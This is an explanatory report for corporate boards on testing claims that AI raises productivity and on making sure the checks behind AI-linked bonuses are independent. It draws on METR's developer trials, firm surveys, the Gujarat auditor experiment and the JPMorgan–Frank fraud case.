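Coalition Technologies, a Los Angeles marketing and web design agency with about 250 employees, has 16 years of performance data for each position. It pays bonuses for AI projects based on measured time savings or extra output, according to *Before rewarding AI use, this company had to prove it worked first* (Dunham, 2026). The agency's president, Jordan Brannon, gives the example of a task that took nine hours and now takes three. Little else would explain a drop that large soon after a new tool arrives. A 3% fall in a department's costs is much harder to attribute to AI without a comparison group.

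Baselines are easy to distort after the AI launch. Management may choose an unusually bad year, and results tend to improve after a bad year anyway. Staff may estimate from memory how long a task used to take, or the definition of the task may change to leave out checking. To prevent this, the board can record the formula, the data source and at least 12 months of figures in its minutes before the launch. Any business with busy seasons needs the full year.

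### When staff think they are faster

Many companies skip all this and ask employees how much time AI saves them, so employees have to guess how long each job would have taken without it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how far wrong such guesses can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each. Because they had listed the tasks first, AI could not raise the score by splitting work into smaller pieces. The researchers calculated

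change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A programmer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% would guess that the task needed about 149 minutes without it, and would report saving about 30 minutes when AI had added 19. A company that adds up thousands of such reports can announce a large time saving even though AI slowed the work down.

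The 19% figure is now out of date. It comes from 16 people who used the AI tools of early 2025 on large, mature programs they knew well. A participant also raised a problem with the sample of tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This programmer had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear that the coin toss would rule out using AI on them.

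### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that tasks now took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Margin |
|---|---|---|
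| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The margins of error on both newer estimates include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were probably missing. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and some didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task took. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

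A trial can understate AI's savings if staff choose which tasks to include. For example, an employee might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the employee keeps three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 1 hour out of 14, or 7%. A company can reduce this bias by automatically entering every task of a given kind.

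METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned each participant either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One pilot on one task can't be generalised to a company, but a fixed task stops participants from choosing which tasks to submit.

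Surveys remain cheaper, but their results depend heavily on how the company words the question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One possible reason is that people use AI to quickly build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive data display that matters little to the project. METR could check published work for two of the seven people who made the largest claims, and it judged that both had overstated the value. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, so the medians may not describe technical workers in general.

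### What studies of companies have found

Some of the company studies listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) show clear gains. Chen and Stratton examined records of 200 million work events at companies around the world, using the dates each company adopted the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They found moderate gains in code activity and completed tasks, with no loss of quality. Another study, of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024, found that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, mostly at large firms.

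Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots affected pay and working hours by linking survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official employment records. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, such as customer support and accounting. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch, and did the same for workplaces. By December 2024, they could rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%, even among daily users and people who reported large time savings. However, their data from company accounts ended in 2022, so they could not test whether workers produced more in the same hours.

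Executives report little effect from AI when a central bank or university surveys them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they reported a gain of 0.29% and expected 1.4% over the next three years. These averages are rough because executives chose from broad ranges and the researchers assigned a number to each range.

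Companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). These companies are larger than most surveyed companies and may have gained more from AI, but they also have more reason to sound successful because they are speaking to investors.

Company-level data don't settle whether AI improves results. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that firms with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The gains may not have arrived yet, or less productive firms may be keener to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit. Federal Reserve staff judged the effects on productivity across the American economy to be small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

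A large gain on one task can be a tiny gain for the company. If AI cuts the time for a fifth of a department's work by 25%, the department saves 5% of its time. If that department accounts for a tenth of the payroll, the time saved is worth 0.5% of the company's payroll. A director who hears that AI cuts the time for a task by 25% can do this calculation in the meeting.

All these results date quickly. The Danish records end before AI agents were in wide use, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A null result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence against a claim about this year's tools. A company's own pilot dates just as quickly, so the company may need to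 repeat it after each major change of model. Even good access to internal data may not give a clear answer. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

### Finding the savings in the accounts

If AI saves money, some line in the accounts should eventually change. Suppose management reports that AI saved a customer service department 50,000 hours, worth $2.5 million at $50 an hour. The department's figures might look like this.

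| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | $20.0 million | $19.2 million |
| Contractors | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| AI software and the staff who maintain it | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Refunds and repeated work | $1.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Total cost | $23.1 million | $23.8 million |
| Cases handled | 1.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Cost per case | $23.10 | $21.64 |

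Total costs rose, because spending on contractors, AI and errors increased by more than the $0.8 million drop in payroll that management might present as proof of savings. But the department also handled 10% more cases. If its costs normally rise in step with volume, it would have spent $25.4 million without AI, so it saved about $1.6 million. If only half its costs depend on volume, the saving is closer to $0.5 million. The finance department can usually tell which assumption is more accurate by looking at earlier busy years. The board still needs a comparison group, because other things may have lowered costs too.

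"Hours saved" often don't show up in the accounts because they come in small pieces. If 2,000 employees each save half an hour a week, the company gains about 50,000 hours a year, but half an hour per person isn't enough to eliminate anyone's job. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. The company can benefit if those other tasks are valuable, so a useful follow-up question is what those employees finished this year that they didn't finish last year.

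AI also creates work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks in the Danish survey consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the new work fell on people who didn't use chatbots, such as teachers who had to respond to their students' use of AI. An estimate of hours saved that covers only chatbot users will miss that work.

Finance chiefs' own answers don't always add up. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 financial executives how AI had changed their revenue, their headcount and their output per worker. The first two answers imply the third:

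growth in revenue per worker ≈ growth in revenue − growth in headcount

On average, the implied gain for 2025 was about 0.6%, and the gain that executives reported directly was larger. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind real improvements, and they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so optimism in both sets of answers would also produce this match. A board can ask its own executives for all three numbers and check whether they are consistent.

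Baslandze and colleagues also found that the gains were linked most strongly to better products and to reaching or serving customers, with little sign of a link to cutting labour costs. A committee that looks only for lower costs could therefore miss a real benefit. Management should say before the year starts whether it expects the gain in cost, volume, quality or revenue. Otherwise it can later pick whichever line of the accounts improved and credit AI.

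### Layoffs credited to AI

Job cuts alone don't show that AI works, though executives sometimes present them as evidence. A company can also cut jobs because sales are weak or because it hired too many people, and "AI" sounds better to investors than either reason. If a company with 1,000 employees and $200 million in sales dismisses 50 people and its sales hold steady, its sales per employee rise by about 5%, even if it uses no AI.

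Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), by Mark Ma, reports that productivity had no measurable link to management's optimism about AI, but did have one to layoffs tied to AI announcements. Layoffs can raise output per worker even if AI does none of the work, so the second link is poor evidence that software replaced the workers.

Employment records also give reason for caution about attributing job losses to AI. US researchers have found that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs more than others. Their method can't detect an effect that is the same for adopters and non-adopters, for example if all employers hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve. Carollo and colleagues find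 some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, so AI may well be replacing some jobs.

Where AI reduces staffing, the first sign may be fewer new hires. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less. Directors can compare actual hiring with planned hiring and ask whether the gap is largest where the company uses AI.

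When a company announces job cuts, the board can learn most by asking who now does the work of the people who left. If an AI agent does it, the agent's logs should show those tasks. If the work has gone to contractors or overtime, as happened with overtime at Commonwealth Bank, or if queues have grown, the cuts are ordinary cost-cutting, and the board should not also pay an AI bonus for them.

### Rewarding use before results arrive

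Comparisons and accounts take time, but boards decide bonuses every year. Haggerty points out that AI investments may need several years to pay off. Companies first have to train people and rearrange work, and their productivity may dip in the meantime. A committee that pays only for proven savings could discourage an executive from starting the projects that take longest to show results.

In that early period, a usage figure can be informative, since a tool that nobody opens can't help. Employers can also influence use. In Denmark, 7% of workers used chatbots daily where the employer took no initiative, compared with 28% where it encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training. Workers whose employers encouraged use also reported larger benefits. Part of that difference may come from other ways in which those employers differ, and the benefits are the workers' own estimates.

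Coalition Technologies does the opposite and rewards AI use only after it has measured a gain. This avoids paying for wasted use, but few companies have 16 years of data to test against. Coalition's bonuses also reward small, finished improvements to single tasks, while an executive redesigning a whole department may go two years without a comparable result.

An early usage goal is easier to justify for a tool that has already done well in a small trial. But the goal gives the executive a reason to put the tool in every unit as fast as possible, which would leave no comparison group. If the committee wants to judge results later, it should agree with management beforehand which units will wait, and set the usage goal only for the others.

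## Who can check the numbers, and what makes a check trustworthy?

Comparison groups and cost tables are only as reliable as the figures that go into them, and the executive's own staff usually supply those figures. Directors can have the figures tested by the company's internal auditors, the firm that audits the accounts, a specialist firm, or a tester who works for the board alone. But a reassuring report from any of these may mean very little if management chose the checker, wrote the instructions or handed over the data.

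### What the audit of the accounts leaves out

Outside auditors do not check every number that affects an executive's pay, though directors may assume they do. Their opinion covers the financial statements and, at larger American companies, the controls over financial reporting. An automation rate is part of neither. The auditors will usually check that the company recorded the bonus correctly and paid what the committee approved, but they have little reason to test the rate that set the bonus.

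AI bonuses are also small next to the errors auditors look for. By a common rule of thumb, an error matters to investors if it reaches 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $50 million at a company that earns $1 billion before tax. About $900,000 of the Ralph Lauren chief executive's pay depended on the AI scorecard, far below that threshold. Auditors look at executives' pay more closely than its size alone would justify, but mainly to see whether the company reported it properly.

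### Choosing a checker

Internal auditors are employees who test the company's controls and usually report what they find to the audit committee. They know where the logs are and cost little extra. But the chief executive or finance chief often influences their budget and careers, and the auditors may never have examined an AI agent's records.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets the main international rules for checking anything other than past financial results. It requires an outside practitioner who wants to rely on internal auditors to judge first whether the auditors' position in the company supports their objectivity, how competent they are, whether they work systematically, and whether the particular piece of work is good enough. Directors can ask the same questions before relying on internal audit themselves.

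The firm that audits the accounts can check the AI metric as a separate job. It knows the company and has to follow independence rules, though it may not want to upset management over a minor bonus goal. Few accountants know how AI agents record their work, so the firm may bring in an expert. The firm remains responsible for the conclusion, and its report must not suggest otherwise. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for jobs that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

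A specialist in data or software testing will understand the logs better, but may not follow an assurance standard and may also sell AI tools or advice to the same company. Directors also shouldn't treat a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as proof of an automation rate, because it covers a company's procedures for handling the technology.

The board can also hire a firm to run a test that doesn't rely on the company's figures. The firm could submit 100 ordinary claims through normal-looking customer accounts, or phone customers whose claims were supposedly settled by software. The executive's staff must not know which claims are tests, because they could handle those claims differently. Prosecutors and the SEC allege that Nate's founder gave investors' orders special treatment. Such a test shows how well the system works, but it can't confirm how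 many claims the system handled during the year.

ISAE 3000 is general enough to cover an AI metric, provided the company can define the metric clearly. Auditors used it for sustainability figures before those had their own standard. In 2021, 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent for this work, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. A general standard leaves more of the definition to the company, so directors have to examine that definition more closely.

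### What the checker will sign

Assurance is an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on whether reported information meets stated criteria. It comes at two levels.

For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion on whether the numbers are materially correct. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. This work may be mostly interviewing staff and looking for odd trends, with little testing of controls or evidence from outside the company. The practitioner concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a material error, and the report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

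With *agreed-upon procedures*, the practitioner carries out steps the client has chosen and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. American accountants follow similar standards from their professional body, the AICPA, which calls the three services an examination, a review and an agreed-upon procedures engagement.

Applied to the insurer that reported 70% automation, the three reports might read as follows.

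| Type of report | What the checker might write |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the company calculated the 70% rate, in all material respects, according to its stated definition. |
| Limited assurance | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not calculate the 70% rate according to its stated definition. |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We drew 200 of the 56,000 claims at random. Employees had worked on 57 of them, and customers had reopened another 21. |

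All three reports could be correct. Software settled 56,000 of 80,000 eligible claims under the company's definition, so the strongest form of assurance could confirm a figure that misleads the board. Directors would learn much more here from the agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance.

The practitioner has some influence over how a metric is defined. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's users. A practitioner who thinks "settled by software" is misleading when it includes claims an employee corrected should ask for a better definition or turn the job down. For a new metric, this discussion may be more useful to the board than the signed report, so directors should ask which definitions the practitioner objected to.

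Agreed-upon procedures depend on the client choosing the right steps. If the committee asks a firm only to count the entries marked "automated", the firm will fulfil the request by reporting 56,000.

### When the company being checked hires the checker

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when the party being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

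Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

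Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The rest kept the old system for comparison. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace that auditor.
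- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

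Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of factories, where a reading was legal without looking suspiciously low.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
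| Back-check readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but didn't disappear, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution in the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

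The factories also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of less water pollution. Part of that gap comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cut pollution most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

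Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Pollution readings under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, and didn't jump under the old one, which suggests that the pay change contributed. But that comparison relies on assumptions about how readings would otherwise have changed, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

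The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a board can't cut off a factory's electricity as a regulator can, and software logs differ from smokestacks. It applies best to the auditor's position. If the executive chooses the firm that checks the AI metric, negotiates its fee and can offer it more work, the firm is in the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system. The audit committee can instead choose the firm itself, set a flat fee in advance, and bar the firm from other work for the executive's department for a year or two. This will cost more, as it did in Gujarat, where the flat fee was nearly twice the market price.

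Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from company finance. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Paying a checker to keep quiet

Jean Tirole explained this problem in theory long before the Gujarat experiment, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). He added a supervisor to the usual model of principal and agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent had an easy job and therefore deserves less pay, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. Since the agent loses money if the principal sees the proof, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent that, the principal must either pay the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof as the agent would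 pay to hide it, or reduce what the agent stands to gain. So a bigger bonus for an AI metric makes it more expensive to keep the checker honest.

The payment needn't be a bribe. It could be a consulting contract next year. Suppose a lenient report would bring the firm future work worth G, and a second check would expose the leniency with probability p and cost the firm L in lost business and reputation. Ignoring conscience and professional pride, the firm does better by reporting honestly when

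p × L > G

If the future work is worth $150,000 and the board rechecks one report in five, the firm must stand to lose more than $750,000. If the board always rechecks, a loss of $150,000 is enough.

Kofman and Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) models a principal who can use two auditors: an internal one, who is cheap but may collude with the manager, and an external one, who is expensive but won't. The principal can deter collusion by sometimes sending in the external auditor. A board could similarly have internal audit test the AI metric every year and hire an outside firm to repeat part of that work at unpredictable intervals.

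These models assume that checkers deliberately weigh gains against losses. Duflo and colleagues cite a psychological argument by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome much of this bias, since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

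### How JPMorgan checked Frank's customers

An independent check doesn't help much if the checker's instructions are too narrow. In 2021 the American bank JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a start-up that helped students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, said 4.25 million users had opened an account with their name, email address and phone number. The true number was about 300,000, according to FDIC OIG's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*.

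JPMorgan asked for proof, but an invented list could have passed all the tests it requested. According to the bank's complaint in its later lawsuit, it asked on 1 August 2021 how many customer accounts had complete data, how many had partial data, and what share of the partial records contained each item. It also wanted to confirm that items such as email addresses were in the right format.

Javice objected to sharing the list on privacy grounds. The two sides agreed that Acxiom, a data management firm, would examine it for the bank, and that Frank could replace email and home addresses with random codes. Frank's engineering director had refused to invent customers, so Javice hired an outside data scientist, who created 4,265,085 of them. The privacy arrangement removed the details most likely to expose the list. When the data scientist warned that made-up email addresses would look fake,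 Javice agreed to use codes instead.

Acxiom correctly confirmed that the file had more than 4.25 million rows. JPMorgan's head of the deal testified that Acxiom had called the data "consistent" with Javice's numbers, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan thought BofA wanted to buy Javice's firm, banker says*. Javice texted the JPMorgan executive, "Exact count match as expected". Acxiom's contract for the check was with Javice's company, Frank. Within four minutes of receiving the results, Javice told Acxiom to destroy the list. The purchase agreement was dated 8 August, a week after JPMorgan's request.

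Almost 350 people worked on JPMorgan's due diligence, but the check on the customer list cost $1,695, or about a dollar for every $100,000 of the purchase price. That figure comes from an expert for Javice's co-defendant, Olivier Amar, according to *JPMorgan set to relive ‘huge mistake’ at Javice fraud trial* (Van Voris and Levitt, 2025). An Acxiom executive testified that the bank had twice turned down chances to verify the user numbers, according to *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice’s User Data, Witness Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Neither witness was neutral, since the defence wanted to blame the bank and Acxiom had a reputation to protect. But the bank's own complaint also describes a request that did not include checking whether the customers were real.

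JPMorgan discovered the fraud through an ordinary marketing test. In early 2022 it asked for the customer list, and Javice and Amar supplied names they had bought from data companies. The bank emailed 400,000 of these supposed customers. Only 28% of the messages arrived, and people opened 1.1% of those, compared with 99% and 30% in its usual campaigns. A jury convicted Javice and Amar in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison. If the bank had emailed a few hundred customers before the purchase, it would probably have had the same warning.

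Another bidder had asked a better question about a different number, Frank's count of website visitors. It asked whether the count meant unique visitors, and Frank's bankers said it covered "impressions", which include repeat visits. The bidder withdrew less than 24 hours later, though it may have had other reasons.

Acxiom's work resembled an agreed-upon procedures engagement, but the procedures did not test whether the customers were real. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must normally refuse an assurance job if the client's limits would prevent a conclusion. A firm asked for reasonable assurance that Frank had 4.25 million customers would probably have had to contact some of them or decline the work. Directors who commission a check on an AI metric should therefore specify the claim they want tested and let the checker suggest the steps.

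### Checking 200 claims out of 56,000

The insurer's checker doesn't have to examine all 56,000 claims that the company called automated. Software settled 34,000 of them, or 61%, with no employee involved and no customer reopening the claim. A checker who doesn't know this can estimate it by drawing 200 claims at random and looking up what happened to each. The margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

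where p is the share the checker finds and n is the number of claims in the sample. With p at 0.61 and n at 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points. In about 19 out of 20 such samples, the checker would find that between 54% and 68% of the claims were truly automated. That works out to between 30,000 and 38,000 of the 100,000 claims the insurer received, so the board would know that the strict rate was somewhere between 30% and 38%, far below the 70% it had seen.

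A larger sample gives a more precise answer, but review time rises quickly. The hours below are based on an assumed 20 minutes per claim.

| Claims in the sample | Margin of error | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 17 |
| 200 | 7 points | 67 |
| 800 | 3 points | 267 |
| 3,200 | 2 points | 1,067 |

The size of the company barely affects the precision of the check. A sample of 200 would be almost exactly as precise if the insurer had 5.6 million automated claims. At $300 an hour, 67 hours of work costs about $20,000, which is reasonable when several hundred thousand dollars of bonuses depend on the result.

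A sample of 200 claims will probably expose a large exaggeration but can easily miss a small one. If 1% of the entries are made up, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are, the chance is only 18%. The sample is also too small to distinguish a rate of 58% from one of 62%, so if the executive has barely reached the target, the committee needs a bigger sample or has to accept that it can't be sure.

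The checker also needs a written rule for classifying each claim, including how to treat an approval that took two seconds. Two reviewers can classify the same 200 claims separately and compare their answers. If they disagree about 30 of them, the rule is too vague to base a bonus on.

### Why the checker must draw the sample

The arithmetic works only if every claim has the same chance of selection. Suppose management gives the checker a list that omits the 16,000 claims that employees worked on. A random sample from the other 40,000 would show that about 85% were truly automated. If management picks the 200 claims itself, the result could be 100%. The checker should take the log straight from the system after the year has ended, choose the claims, and tell the claims department which ones only when the files are needed.

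Even then, the log may be incomplete. To test this, the checker can take, say, 50 payments from the insurer's bank statements and look for each one in the log. If several are missing, either someone has removed claims or the system doesn't record them all. The log's total should also match a count from another source, such as the number of claims that customers submitted. Frank's checker had no outside total to compare with the file.

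The checker should sample claims from the last weeks of the year separately and review them after customers have had time to reopen them.

### Which records are hardest to alter

The same number can come from several records, and some are much easier to change than others. A board might rank them like this, from hardest to change to easiest.

| Evidence | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|
| Answers the checker gets directly from customers, banks or suppliers | Persuade the outsider to help |
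| Supplier invoices and payroll records in the finance department | Hide or alter documents, which then no longer match the company's payments |
| System logs that the executive's staff can read but not edit | Create real but pointless activity |
| Logs or spreadsheets that the staff can edit | Delete, relabel or filter entries |
| Dashboards | Change the formula behind the number |
| Management slides and estimates of hours saved | Write a different number |

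An invoice is safer evidence if the checker gets a copy from the supplier, because staff can edit a PDF. A log's place in the table depends on who has permission to change it, so the checker should ask early for a list of those people. If the list includes anyone whose bonus depends on the metric, the board should treat the log more like a spreadsheet.

A checker gets the most from using token bills and logs together, because the bills are hard to alter but show little about the work done, while the logs can show what happened to each claim but are easier to tamper with. Suppose the log shows that AI agents handled 30,000 claims in a quarter, and a trial run shows that a typical claim uses about 20,000 tokens. The supplier should have billed for about 600 million tokens. If it billed for only 200 million, enough for 10,000 claims, then either the log includes claims that no AI agent worked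 on or the trial run was unrepresentative. ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner who finds conflicting evidence like this to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict.

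## What can directors find out for themselves?

Between formal checks, directors can ask questions, watch the systems work and talk to the staff who use them. They meet the executives every few weeks, whereas an outside checker may see the logs once a year.

### How much boards know about AI

Many directors say their boards know too little about AI. In a 2026 survey cited in PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, 71% named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. In another survey, 66% said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Hawkins, 2026) attributes that survey to the consultancy McKinsey.

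BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and directors, found that 75% of directors thought they knew at least as much about AI as their peers. Nearly 40% of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy, and more than a third said their boards overestimated what AI could replace. Chief executives may be inclined to criticize the boards that supervise them, but if they are right, many directors would too readily believe a claimed 70% automation rate.

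Company disclosures give conflicting figures on boards' AI expertise. EY puts the share of S&P 500 companies with AI experience on the board at 37%, while a report quoted by Hawkins puts the share with AI-related expertise at 13%. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of individual directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. There is no standard definition of AI expertise, so companies can define it as loosely as they define AI adoption.

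### Does expertise help?

The best evidence on expert directors comes from accounting. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) compared 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 that did not, matched by size and industry. Only 18% of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44% of the others. If 3% of all companies restate in a given year, this implies a rate of about 1.3% for companies with such a director and 4.3% for those without. The share of independent directors on the board made no measurable difference.

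Well-run companies might be better at attracting financial experts as directors. Agrawal and Chadha checked whether companies with a financial expert had been more profitable beforehand and found almost no connection, although profitability is a crude measure of good management. Their finding survived in the version published in 2005. But Rich (2009) examined 1,590 appointments to audit committees between 2003 and 2005 and found no overall change in the quality of financial reports after an accounting expert joined. Some of those companies may have appointed an expert mainly to satisfy new rules. In a survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that many board studies don't separate how companies choose directors from what those directors then achieve.

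The most quoted evidence on AI comes from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research. In *Digitally Savvy Boards*, Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) studied 28,779 directors of 2,788 American companies with revenues above $1 billion. They used software to search the directors' published biographies for keywords that suggest knowledge of new technology, and counted a board as "savvy" if at least three directors qualified.

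| Keywords used | Year | Savvy boards | Link to company performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2019 | 24% | About 30% better than industry peers on several measures |
| Original list | 2024 | 72% | None |
| New list, with more AI terms | 2024 | 26% | Return on equity 10.9 points above the industry average, against 3.8 points below for the rest |

The gap in the last row is large, but it shows only a correlation. Bigger and more profitable companies can attract sought-after directors, and the companies with savvy boards were much bigger. The original list had also stopped predicting performance by 2024, so Weill and colleagues wrote a new one. This was reasonable because the technology had changed, but trying a second list also raises the odds of finding a link by chance. Return on equity also doesn't measure whether these directors are any better at catching a false automation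 rate.

Weill and colleagues found in 2019 that companies with only one or two savvy directors did no better than those with none. One board chair told them that two such directors "talked mostly to each other". A company that recruits a single AI expert to reassure shareholders may therefore gain little, unless the other directors learn enough to join the discussion. Investors don't seem to demand an expert. Those who spoke to EY wanted more precise descriptions of directors' technology skills, and most cared about how the whole board was learning.

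Accounting experts can check a company's accounts against common rules. AI experts know the technology, but there are no common rules for counting "tasks completed by AI". Directors without AI expertise can still ask how the company counts them.

### Why a tough board may hear less

The answers depend on what the chief executive is willing to tell the board. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors the chief executive's decisions. Frank information improves the board's advice, but it also helps the board to overrule the chief executive, who values being in control. In simplified notation, the chief executive shares information when

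A ≥ I × k × (B − C)

Here A is what better advice is worth to the chief executive, and I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. A more independent board monitors harder. The term k is how much sharing information raises the chance that a fully independent board overrules the chief executive, and B is the value the chief executive places on keeping control. C is the small benefit the chief executive gets, when overruled, from the better choice a well-informed board makes.

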